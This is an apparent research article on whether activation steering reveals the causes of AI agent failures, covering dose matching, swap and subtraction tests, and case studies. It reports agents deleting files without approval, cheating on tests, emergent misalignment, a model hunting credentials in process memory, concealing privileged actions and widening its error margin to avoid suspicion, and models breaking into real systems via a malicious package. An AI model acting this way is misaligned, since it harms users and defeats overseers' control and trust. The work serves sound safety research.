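The researcher should first plot the steered projections on the same axis as the unsteered ones. Suppose the permission projection has a natural range from −6 to 14 and a median of 4, and the activation norm is 100. A coefficient of +0.1 adds 10, which pushes about half of the tokens above the range. A coefficient of +0.2 adds 20, the full width of the range, so almost every token ends up above it. The rise from 18% to 37% at +0.1 is then partly a response to values within the natural range, while the 61% at +0.2 comes almost entirely from values above it.

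A researcher can cap the dose by replacing each projection p with min(p + 10, 14). A token at 2 moves to 12, and a token at 8 stops at 14 instead of 18. Tokens already above 14 should keep their values, since the cap would otherwise lower them. If deletions still rise under the cap, the effect doesn't depend on extreme projections. She could also set the projection to values recorded in runs that ended in deletions. Effects within the natural range may be small, and detecting a rise from 18% to 22% with 80% power takes about 1,570 runs at each dose.

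The r√2 example shows why she also has to look at the activation as a whole. Comparing norms is easy, and an unusual norm is a warning, but the test isn't very sensitive, so a normal norm is only weak evidence that the model reaches such states unaided. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and α times as long, the new norm is √(1 + α²) times the old one. A dose of 25% of the norm therefore lengthens the activation by only 3%, and even a dose of 100% lengthens it by 41%.

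To test whether steering pushes a model into states it never reaches unaided, a researcher can measure how far each steered activation is from its nearest neighbors among several thousand unsteered ones, then do the same for unsteered activations held out of that set. If the steered distances are much larger, the dose has pushed the activations outside the region the model reaches without steering. Grant and colleagues also fit a flat surface to the nearest natural activations and measure how far the steered activation lies from it, which separates movement along the natural region from movement away from it.

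The researcher should repeat these measurements several layers later. If the model corrects small displacements, as in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, a departure from normal activations at layer 20 may have disappeared by layer 30. If it has grown instead, the later layers are processing activations unlike those they normally receive.

### Testing whether the unnatural part matters

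Grant and colleagues propose a way to check whether a departure is harmless. They split the steered activation into its projection onto the fitted surface and the remainder, then add only the remainder to a range of natural activations. If the outputs hardly change, the remainder probably didn't cause the original effect. They warn that the test is approximate and can miss changes that appear only in contexts outside the test set. For the file-deleting agent, the researcher could also steer with only the part that lies along the surface and count deletions again.

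Examining the network's units gives more direct evidence. A researcher can list the units that become active under steering but never do so in thousands of unsteered runs, switch them off, and repeat the sweep. If steering no longer increases deletions, the increase depended on a pathway that was inactive in the unsteered runs. If the increase remains, those units weren't necessary for it, although steering could still be activating the other units in a combination that doesn't occur without steering.

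A newer option is to repair the steered activation. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model to produce realistic activations by removing noise step by step. Adding some noise to a steered activation and having the model remove it should move the activation back to the natural region while preserving its meaning. This matters because steering vectors in the study's experiments often had to be at least as long as the activation.

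If deletions remain frequent after the repair, they probably don't depend on the unnatural part of the activation. If the deletion rate returns to 18%, the repair may have undone the steering, so she should check the projection on the permission direction before drawing a conclusion.

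## Does inducing a failure show how it arises unaided?

Suppose the researcher keeps her doses within the range the permission projection covers in ordinary work, and adding the vector still makes the file-deleting agent delete more files without approval. Even a clean dose-response curve can't establish the involvement claim, which is that the same direction produced the unapproved deletions in the 18% of runs she didn't steer.

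### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Adding the direction makes unapproved deletions more frequent.
2. Before unaided deletions, the projection on the direction was higher than at similar points in runs where the agent asked first.
3. That difference was large enough to change the deletion rate noticeably.
4. The model responds to a difference that arises by itself in the same way as to one that a researcher adds.

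If all four are true, the direction contributed to the unaided failures. The sweep supports only the premise about adding the direction.

Inducing a failure may not show how it arises unaided, because one behavior can have several causes. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), several distinct directions controlled refusal about equally well. A researcher who found only one of them would get a convincing dose-response curve, even if the model's ordinary refusals relied on another.

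A single label may also cover several behaviors. The impossible coding tasks in *Breaking Bad* come from the ImpossibleBench benchmark. *Hodoscope* (2026) compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on ordinary ones. The cheating fell into separate groups, such as editing the tests, writing code for special cases, and keeping hidden variables to fool the tests. A steering direction might cause one of these behaviors but not the others.

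Something else may also be raising the projection onto the permission direction. Suppose that during long sessions the agent loses track of the instruction to ask first. The deletion then looks settled to the agent, and the permission projection rises. The projection would be high before unaided deletions, and adding the vector would cause deletions, but the unaided ones would happen because the instruction was lost. The lost instruction might lead to deletions by raising the projection, or the rise might be a side effect that doesn't contribute to them. To find out, the researcher has to return the projection to its usual value in those runs and see whether the deletions stop.

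A direction can pass even that test and explain very little. If the model has a direction for "call the delete command next", its activations will project strongly onto that direction before every deletion, and removing the direction will prevent the deletions. The direction is a step in causing the deletion, but the researcher still doesn't know why the agent chose to delete.

Finally, the doses may be far larger than any difference that occurs without steering. In the previous section's toy network, steering along a direction that did not contribute to any unsteered failure raised the failure rate from 16% to 98%.

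### Controlling a model and explaining it

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory of when a simple description of a neural network, such as "The agent checks whether it has permission, then deletes", accurately captures what the network computes. Its central tool is the interchange intervention, a generalization of activation patching in which the researcher copies part of the model's internal state from one input to another. If that part stores whether the agent has permission, copying it from an approved task into one awaiting approval should make the agent act as if the user had approved.

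If interchange interventions on part of a model have the effects that the description predicts, the researcher can control the model by changing that part. Geiger and colleagues stress that the reverse doesn't hold. In their extreme case, part of the activation has the same value on every input, like the dormant number in the copying network. Steering it may change the output, but swapping it between two inputs never will. They write that an analysis without interchange interventions "will fail to uncover how the network reasons", although it may reveal how to control it.

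Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the two kinds of intervention in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit inside the model without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% when they edited random directions. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the model was using the altered value in its calculation and the edit wasn't just pushing it towards one answer.

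They then tested function vectors, a common kind of steering vector made from the outputs of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens). One model had to translate English words into Spanish after ten worked examples, and another had to put verbs into the past tense. The researchers shuffled the answers in the examples to hide the task, then intervened at the last token to try to restore the right answer. They measured how much each intervention raised the log-odds of the right answer, as a percentage of the gain from replacing the activation at the chosen layer and every later one with activations from the unshuffled prompt.

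| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector as long as the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the unshuffled prompt, one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for the two prompts. The vector at its natural size and the model's own activation from the prompt it could solve both had almost no effect. Steering at that layer therefore restored the answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it.

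The 100% mark is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing the last layer's activation at the last token always determines the answer. The chosen layers were also early (block 7 in Qwen, block 8 in Llama), where the last token had probably not yet collected much information from the examples, so a swap at a later layer might have worked. Shih and colleagues studied one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. Their result shows that strong steering can work through a state the model doesn't use, but not how common this is.

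### Swapping activations between a failing and a non-failing run

To use this test on the file-deleting agent, the researcher needs two transcripts of the same task from which the agent deletes files at different rates, say in 50% of restarts from one and 5% from the other. She can find them by resampling from many transcripts. Both should end with the same text, such as the same folder listing, so that the tokens line up. Two restarts from the same point won't work, because the model computes identical activations up to that point, and only the random choice of later tokens separates a run that deletes from a run that asks.

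She then copies activations for those tokens from the first transcript into the second in three ways:

| What she copies | If deletions rise from 5% to nearly 50% |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | This layer and these tokens carry the difference |
| Only the projection on the permission direction | The direction is enough to carry it |
| Everything except that projection | Other parts of the activation are enough without it |

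If copying the whole activation has no effect, the difference lies at other layers or tokens, and the test doesn't show whether the permission direction matters. If both partial swaps work, the model has at least two ways of producing the deletion. Grant and colleagues proved that copying only a projection can still produce a combination of values that no input produces, so she should check that the altered activations resemble natural ones. She should also make the swaps in reverse, from the second transcript into the first, to see whether the deletions stop.

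### What was the projection before the failure?

A test that takes less work is to record the projection just before the agent fails and compare it with the projection at a matched point where the agent behaved well. If the researcher compares unapproved deletions with ordinary file reads, any direction related to deleting will stand out. Better matches are points in the same task, at about the same turn, where the agent stopped to ask for approval. Approved deletions are also useful, because the projection onto a true permission direction should be high before those as well.

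She should read the projection before the agent writes anything about the deletion, because afterward it may only reflect that text. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that a direction made by subtracting good answers from bad ones may encode their subject or style. The projection would then be higher in failures simply because their subject or style is different. The permission stories never mention files, which gives some protection against this.

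*Breaking Bad* includes a comparison of this kind. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues aligned 48 cheating runs at the agent's first edit to a test file, and 48 runs without cheating at the turn when cheating runs typically made that edit. Over the ten turns before the edit, the "going badly" projection rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation norm in the cheating runs and by 0.2 percentage points in the others. The two groups separated about five turns before the edit, so cheating can't have caused the rise that came before it.

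The rise within a run separated cheating from non-cheating runs with an AUROC of 0.77. A high level alone was less informative, since 73% of the non-cheating runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated. Projections on other directions, for guilt, shame and remorse, separated the runs almost as well (0.70 to 0.74). The data therefore support the claim that some distress-like state builds up before cheating in Qwen, but they don't show that any one direction represents it.

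OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was given programming problems that came with a forbidden function that returned the answer. The projection was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Yet subtracting the direction lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, while adding it didn't raise cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the projection was already so high in failing runs that it had little room to rise. If so, cheating may depend on this state, but the state doesn't explain why a particular run cheated, because it is also present in many runs that don't cheat.

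### Matching the dose

Even if the projection was higher before failures, the difference may be too small to matter. The researcher can use her sweep to estimate how much it should matter. Suppose the agent's 18% average comes from two kinds of task in roughly equal numbers, routine ones and ones with a deadline:

| | Average permission projection | Unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 1.5 | 5% |
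| Tasks with a deadline | 7.0 | 30% |

The projection is 5.5 units higher on tasks with a deadline than on routine tasks. In her sweep, the log-odds of a deletion rose by about 0.09 per unit, so the difference should add about 0.5. From the routine-task baseline, that would raise the log-odds from −2.94 to −2.44 and the deletion rate from 5% to 8%. The observed rate on tasks with a deadline is 30%. If the causes don't interact, the direction accounts for 3 of the 25 extra percentage points, and something else about deadlines accounts for the other 22.

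The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the effects add in log-odds rather than percentage points, the direction contributes 0.5 of a total difference of 2.1, or about a quarter. Removing it from the tasks with a deadline would then lower their rate from 30% to 21%. The same direction explains 3 percentage points if she adds it to routine tasks and 9 if she removes it from tasks with a deadline, because the baseline rates differ. Attributing a fixed share of failures to a direction is meaningful only if the researcher states which comparison she used.

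She can test the assumption by subtracting 5.5 units on the tasks with a deadline. If the deletion rate fell from 30% to 27%, the effects would add in percentage points, and if it fell to 21%, they would add in log-odds. If it fell close to 5%, deadlines would cause deletions mainly in combination with the permission signal, and the estimate of 3 percentage points would be badly wrong. She needs about 370 runs at each dose to detect a fall to 21%, and about 3,550 to detect a fall to 27%.

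The same calculation predicts a small effect for *Breaking Bad*. On the task where the unsteered agent cheated 41% of the time, adding 12.5% of the norm raised the rate to 75%, an increase of 1.46 in log-odds. The natural rise before cheating exceeded the rise in other runs by 2.1% of the norm. If the log-odds increase in proportion to the dose, that difference would add about 0.25 and raise the rate from 41% to 47%. On the task with a 97% cheating rate, removing the same amount would lower the rate only to 96%.

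Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues similarly conclude that the natural rise, which they put at about a tenth of their effective steering dose, probably explains only part of unaided cheating. They add that the true share could be larger because they steered at one layer, while the state was present across many. A natural rise may therefore influence the model at several points at once. Adding the natural difference at each of those layers would match the natural rise better.

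### Subtracting the direction from unaided failures

Subtraction tests involvement more directly than addition because it starts from failures that the researcher didn't cause. But subtracting a large vector can do more than remove what was there. At α = −0.25, the largest dose that left the Qwen agent's abilities intact, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues moved the projection from roughly 6% of the norm to about −19%, whereas it was near 1% in runs on solvable tasks. The fall in cheating from 97% to 39% is strong evidence for the influence claim, but it doesn't show that the natural rise in the projection caused 58 percentage points of cheating.

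They also subtracted other vectors of the same size. Subtracting a random vector did not change the rate, but subtracting nostalgia, which has no obvious connection to cheating, lowered it to 83%. Subtracting a direction for impossible tasks lowered it to 80%, and subtracting desperation lowered it to 64%. Some of the 58 points may therefore come from disturbing the model along any emotional direction. To test involvement, the researcher should subtract only the amount by which the projection exceeds its value in matched runs without failures, or set the projection to that value.

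*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, builds a "cheating direction" from contrasting examples and subtracts it while a coding model works on 103 ImpossibleBench tasks. One version steers the model only while it reads the prompt (the prefill stage), and the other also steers it while it writes.

| | Cheating | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.8% | 23.3% |
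| Steering while reading the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Steering throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% |

The model cheated on about 8 tasks without steering, 4 when steered only while reading the prompt, and 1 when steered throughout. If we treat the conditions as independent samples, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.035 for 8 against 1 and about 0.4 for 8 against 4. Steering only while the model read the prompt roughly halved both cheating and honest solutions, as we would expect if it made the model worse at passing tests, whether honestly or by cheating. Steering throughout reduced cheating much more than honest solutions, which is better evidence that the direction is related to cheating, but the difference comes from only a few tasks.

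The thesis also concludes that the model mostly commits to cheating while reading the prompt. On the subset where the model cheated most, steering only during the prompt eliminated cheating, while steering throughout left a rate of 6.3%. The percentages for this subset are consistent with a sample of 16 tasks, so the difference could be a single task. On the full set, steering throughout left less cheating than steering only during the prompt. These results are too limited to show when the model decides to cheat.

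### Why a failed subtraction doesn't rule a direction out

If subtracting the permission direction leaves the deletion rate unchanged, the direction may still have contributed, because a second cause may be enough by itself. Suppose 30 of 100 runs end in an unapproved deletion, and either a high permission signal or losing track of instructions is enough to cause one. In 10 of those 30 runs only the first happened, in 10 only the second, and in 10 both. Removing the permission signal prevents 10 deletions, although the signal was high in 20 of the runs. If the two causes always occurred together, removing one would leave the deletion rate unchanged.

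The researcher may also subtract the direction in the wrong place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports that steering the prompt tokens gave a better balance of low cheating and high accuracy than steering the response tokens. *Steering Away From Shortcuts* found that the cheating direction was spread over many layers, and that subtracting it at one layer wasn't enough. If the model's computation already favors deletion when steering starts, or later layers rebuild the signal from earlier tokens, subtracting the direction at a single layer will fail even when the direction helps cause the behavior.

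Fine-tuning can also produce misalignment despite a penalty on features linked to it. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers penalized a model for activating such features at layer 20, but after two passes through the data, about 32% of its answers were misaligned. Replacing some of its activations with those of the original model made the later layers less able to produce misaligned answers, which suggests that the misalignment had re-formed outside the penalized features. The researchers call this evidence weak but consistent.

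Subtracting a direction can also fail to show an effect because the expected effect is small. If the direction accounts for 3 of 30 points, 100 runs at each dose will usually be too few to detect its effect. Subtraction may work on one task and not another. Subtracting the "going badly" direction from Google's Gemma-4-31B lowered cheating on ImpossibleBench from 42% to 20%, but had no effect on a benchmark where the agent could copy a competitor's work and the instructions didn't clearly forbid it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suspect that the state matters only when the model treats the shortcut as cheating.

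When subtracting a direction doesn't reduce failures, the result is strong evidence against that direction as a cause only if the test was thorough. The researcher must have lowered the projection to its level in runs without failures, at every layer and token where it was raised, and used enough runs to detect the predicted change. Even then, she has shown only that the direction wasn't necessary for those failures.

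### A failure with a known training cause

Emergent misalignment is the spread from narrow harmful training to harmful behavior on unrelated questions. It is a good test of the whole argument because researchers create the failure through training and know what they did. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehavior largely disappeared.

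The failures occur without steering, and researchers can compare the model with an earlier version of itself and with a copy trained on harmless data. Such comparisons are much harder for a misbehavior discovered in a finished model, such as the destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview. However, the phenomenon is somewhat fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that how easily a misaligned model became aligned again depended on the length of the training answers, and it found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures.

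Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the internal change in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, then steered the original model with the top 1,000. For each of the 40 most effective, they tried steering strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical activation norm and kept the largest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. Ten features remained, and the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

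This study covers more of the argument than most steering work. Steering towards the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it made the fine-tuned models less so. The feature's activation also rose in the misaligned models, and the size of the rise perfectly separated them from the aligned ones in the training domains tested. Adding the feature to the original model made the bad advice in the training data more probable. This is evidence about why training would strengthen the feature, since a model can lower its training error by activating it.

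But the doses were set by a limit on incoherence, not by the size of the change that training produced. A dose-matched test would set the feature in the original model to the values it takes in the fine-tuned one, and check whether the two models have the same misalignment rate. A rise in the feature's activation also does not always bring measurable misalignment. It rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which became more deceptive but scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

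If one direction explained the unaided failures, steering along it should also produce the same mixture of failures, not just a similar total. Steering with the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce errors. Each fine-tuned model activated its own mixture of features, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern of misbehavior.

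### How much of the misalignment does a persona direction carry?

Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term "persona vectors" for directions that represent character traits and are computed by subtracting average activations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes two uses of these vectors. One is to screen training data by its projection on a vector. The other is to add the vector during fine-tuning, which prevents the model from acquiring the trait because it gains less by moving in that direction itself. Both uses test whether a direction matters while the failure is forming, which steering a finished model can't do.

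Drake and Eberstadt's experiments show why the harmless control matters. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on secure or insecure code. The models that started out as assistants all moved back towards their state before assistant training, by about the same amount for both kinds of code (cosines of −0.75 to −0.80). Without the secure-code models, that large shift would have looked like a plausible cause of the misalignment. Only the insecure-code models trained with LoRA, a method that learns a small add-on to the weights, moved towards the misaligned persona (cosines of +0.11 to +0.15, compared with about 0 for secure code).

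They then removed the persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice while it answered questions. Misaligned answers fell from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left them near 22%. This is good evidence that the direction accounted for part of the effect but not all of it. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on different bad data didn't eliminate the behavior, so the models seem to have developed similar misbehavior in partly different ways.

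*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the clearest example of the gap between inducing a failure and explaining it. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and used the differences between the two conditions to find a small group of directions. Adding these to the original model at five increasing doses produced misaligned answers at rates of 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

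The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. The directions could induce more misalignment than that, and a dose between the last two on the curve would reproduce the rate, so the curve alone is consistent with the directions causing all of it. But removing them from the fine-tuned model as it generated answers cut the misalignment by only 36%, with an interval from 17% to 52%. Nadaf can't tell whether the rest came through other routes or whether the removal was too weak.

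By contrast, removing the same directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. This suggests that the directions matter more for forming the disposition than for expressing it afterwards. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior in its training data, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play a reckless speaker at all.

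Nadaf also tried to remove the disposition by editing the fine-tuned model's weights, but it persisted. One edit removed only 0.3% of the total change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, so this is another failed removal that provides little evidence about the direction's role.

Steering can produce similar symptoms without training. The post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* applies the single-example method described earlier to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. It reports results for four vectors, each optimized to make the model write a particular piece of malicious code, such as a command that deletes every file on a server. A further vector stopped the model from refusing. With a code vector added, the model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it used words beginning with "surveil"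 in 2 to 27 of the first 100 answers, depending on the vector. No answers contained such words without steering or with the anti-refusal vector alone.

The four code vectors had cosines of only 0.22 to 0.37 with one another. A fifth vector, optimized to make the model say it would enjoy killing all humans, had cosines of about 0.1 with them. Quite different directions can therefore induce much the same misbehavior. Stronger steering shifted the misbehavior from general talk of suppressing dissent to talk of hacking. Nobody had fine-tuned this model on insecure code, so its harmful answers came from the added vectors and not from the training that causes emergent misalignment. To claim that insecure-code training works through one of these vectors, a researcher would have to show that the training moves the model along that vector, and that removing this movement makes misaligned answers less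 common.

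## What has steering shown about misbehavior found in real systems?

Emergent misalignment has a known origin, but companies also find unplanned failures whose causes they have to trace from a transcript. Anthropic published two detailed investigations of such failures in 2026. In April it used steering to study destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview. In September it studied break-ins by several Claude models, mainly by editing the transcripts instead.

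### Destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that, during internal use, early versions of the model sometimes ran commands that were hard or impossible to undo, without enough authorization from the user. They deleted files nobody had asked them to delete, overwrote another developer's work, and changed a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. Anthropic believes that such actions are much rarer and milder in the final version, so it ran its experiments on an earlier one.

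The researchers cut real transcripts just before the destructive action and had the model continue from that point repeatedly. This tests the model in the situations where real failures occurred. But every transcript was chosen because it had ended badly, so the results may not apply to sessions that normally go well.

They then steered the continuations with a large panel of emotion vectors, persona vectors and sparse autoencoder features, adding each one at every token and in some cases at several layers. Three groups had reliable effects:

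| Vectors added | Pauses to think | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Fewer | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

Destructive actions were generally less likely when Mythos Preview wrote out its reasoning in a thinking block before acting. Anthropic found the effect of positive emotions somewhat unexpected, and suggests that they push the model to act at once, while negative emotions and careful personas make it stop and consider the risks. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "calm" had lowered its rate of blackmail, so a vector that makes one failure rarer may make another more common.

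The role of deliberation is inferred from two rates that moved in opposite directions. A direct test would make the model begin every continuation with a thinking block, then check whether the emotion vectors still changed the rate of destructive actions. If they did, the vectors would be affecting those actions through something besides the model's decision to stop and think.

### What one number per vector leaves out

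The main figure doesn't show a dose-response curve. For each vector, it gives the rate of destructive actions when the researchers added the vector minus the rate when they subtracted it. Four invented vectors show how much this can hide:

| Vector | Rate when subtracted | Unsteered rate | Rate when added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | +20 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 40% | +20 |
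| C | 30% | 20% | 50% | +20 |
| D | 5% | 20% | 5% | 0 |

Steering with vector A works in both directions. Subtracting vector B does not prevent any of the failures the model produces on its own. Adding or subtracting vector C makes the model more destructive, so part of C's effect probably comes from disturbing the model. Vector D has a large effect, but its score is zero.

The score does have an advantage over the rate at a single positive dose. An effect that is the same in both directions cancels out, which removes much of the general damage that steering causes. In the first-order approximation, the difference in log-odds is

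L(h + αv) − L(h − αv) ≈ 2α(v · g)

so it isolates the part of the effect that depends on the vector's direction.

The system card doesn't describe a comparison with norm-matched random vectors for this experiment. Positive-emotion vectors raised the rate of destructive actions and negative-emotion vectors lowered it, which partly makes up for that omission because unrelated vectors would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The results are good evidence that the vectors influence destructive actions, but they don't show how the rate changes from dose to dose.

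### The same pattern without steering

Anthropic also looked for the pattern in unsteered transcripts. The researchers compared the model's activations in the turns just before a destructive command with those just before a harmless pause to think, in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, positive-emotion vectors were more active before the destructive commands, and negative-emotion and careful-persona vectors were less active.

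The involvement claim requires this kind of evidence, which a sweep can't provide. However, the two groups of turns differ in more than harm, because one led to a command and the other to a pause. The activations may therefore reflect only whether the model is about to act or think. A third group of turns that led to a harmless command would separate these possibilities.

The size of the contribution is also unknown, because the system card doesn't match the steering dose to the natural difference.

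### Steering towards "unsafe and risky code"

In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, which required a credential the model didn't have. When the model told the user this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A sparse autoencoder feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model suggested tools for dumping that memory.

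Anthropic tested the obvious prediction that steering towards this feature makes the model search for credentials more often. The researchers resampled the transcript at a series of steering strengths, measured as fractions of the average activation norm at the steered layer. A judge model recorded how often the search continued, and the researchers plotted refusals as a separate curve.

Steering the feature in either direction made the model search process memory less. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model didn't consider reading process memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they added it at moderate strength, the model often called the task unsafe and stopped. Across experiments on features of this kind, strong amplification often suppressed the misbehavior well before the text began to degrade, so damage to the model can't explain the decline.

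The feature would look like vector D in the table above. An investigator who tested only positive doses would conclude that the feature protects against credential theft, while one who tested only negative doses would conclude that it causes the theft. Counting refusals separately was also necessary, because a single curve for the hunt would have combined two different reasons for stopping.

The curve comes from one transcript, and its intervals measure only the variation between resamples of that transcript. In some other settings, moderate positive steering made the misaligned action more frequent, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. The system card mentions these results but doesn't include the curves.

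Anthropic believes that such features represent both the forbidden act and a negative connotation. In its view, weak steering makes the idea of the act more prominent, and the model may act on it. Strong steering activates what the company calls a guilt or refusal circuit, which overrides the act. In support, it reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

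That support is weak. The top three matches each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for about 1.7% (0.13²) of its squared length. The vectors for hatred, disgust and rage probably also resemble one another. If so, the ten matches amount to far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

A simpler explanation for the refusals is that steering may have made the user's request look dangerous to the model, because the researchers steered every token, including those in the request. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests in safety training, so this explanation doesn't require any connotation attached to the feature. Steering only the model's own turns, starting after the hunt had begun, would test it.

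### Emotions, or the situations that go with them?

The name "emotion vector" implies that the vector represents an emotion, which Peiris (2026) disputes in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. She proposes that the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about frustrated characters may also point towards "an agent whose way is blocked". Steering along it could then change behavior because it represents that situation rather than frustration. The emotion vectors would not capture any feature of the situation unrelated to all 171 emotions in Anthropic's set.

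Her first evidence is that paranoia and perfectionism had the same effect on destructive actions, although one is an emotion and the other a personality trait. She argues that both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. Anthropic's explanation, that both lead the model to deliberate, accounts for the shared effect equally well.

Peiris also points to an apparent conflict in the system card. Steering toward negative emotions made destructive actions rarer, but in a separate analysis of failing tasks, activation of the "desperate" vector rose before the model cheated and fell once it had found a workaround. In one case, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial reading of the problem, and jumped when it doubted that this would work. Activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied"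 vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

Peiris finds the positive emotions odd because the model had achieved nothing, and thinks the vectors track changes in the situation. But a person can also feel satisfied with a wrong proof. The conflict is also weaker than it looks, because different emotions could affect cheating and file deletion differently.

Her strongest point concerns two cases in which early versions of the model hid their actions. In one, the model found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and wrote the code to erase itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw an answer it was told not to look up, then submitted that answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. For both cases, the system card reports features related to concealment and strategic manipulation, but no emotion vectors.

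Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on these transcripts. If the vectors stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors do not capture the structure that matters for alignment. She also suggests measuring the cosine similarity between the concealment features and the emotion vectors, as Anthropic did for "unsafe and risky code". A third test would check whether features for cheating become active before desperation rises in the failing tasks. If they do, that would suggest that desperation is a by-product.

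The first test would show whether a monitor based on a model's emotion vectors misses concealment, which would be valuable to anyone who plans to use one. It is less suited to deciding between the two hypotheses. Emotions could drive destructive actions and play no part in concealment, so if the vectors didn't respond, that wouldn't settle what they did in the steering study. A response would fit both hypotheses, since Peiris expects the vectors to pick up any situation that people describe emotionally.

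Peiris notes that finding the right representation would require interventions. One option is to write stories that vary emotion and situation independently, such as one about a relaxed character who faces an obstacle and another about a frustrated character who faces none. The researchers could then steer with each component after removing its overlap with the other.

### Break-ins during security tests

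On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a fictional company and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic initially said the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew that explanation as too confident because it relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The assessment covers four incidents, three of them in depth. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model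 repeatedly described all this as a simulation in its written reasoning.

The assessment lists four methods: reading the transcripts, asking the model follow-up questions partway through, reading its activations, and resampling edited transcripts. It doesn't list steering, though a steering sweep could test whether believing in a simulation caused the attacks.

Researchers couldn't tell from the transcripts whether Mythos 5 recognized that it was acting on real systems. The model clearly labeled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When the researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but something in the long transcript changed how it interpreted that evidence. Its answers to follow-up questions also depended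 on the wording. It acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question promised to keep the answer private.

### Changing the text by degrees

Anthropic got its clearest results by editing the transcripts and resampling. Some of these experiments resemble a sweep, but vary the text instead of the activations. In one, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the point of resampling.

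| Turns since the reminder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped | 90% | 55% | 45% | 40% | 0% |

The researchers suspect a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. They found the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

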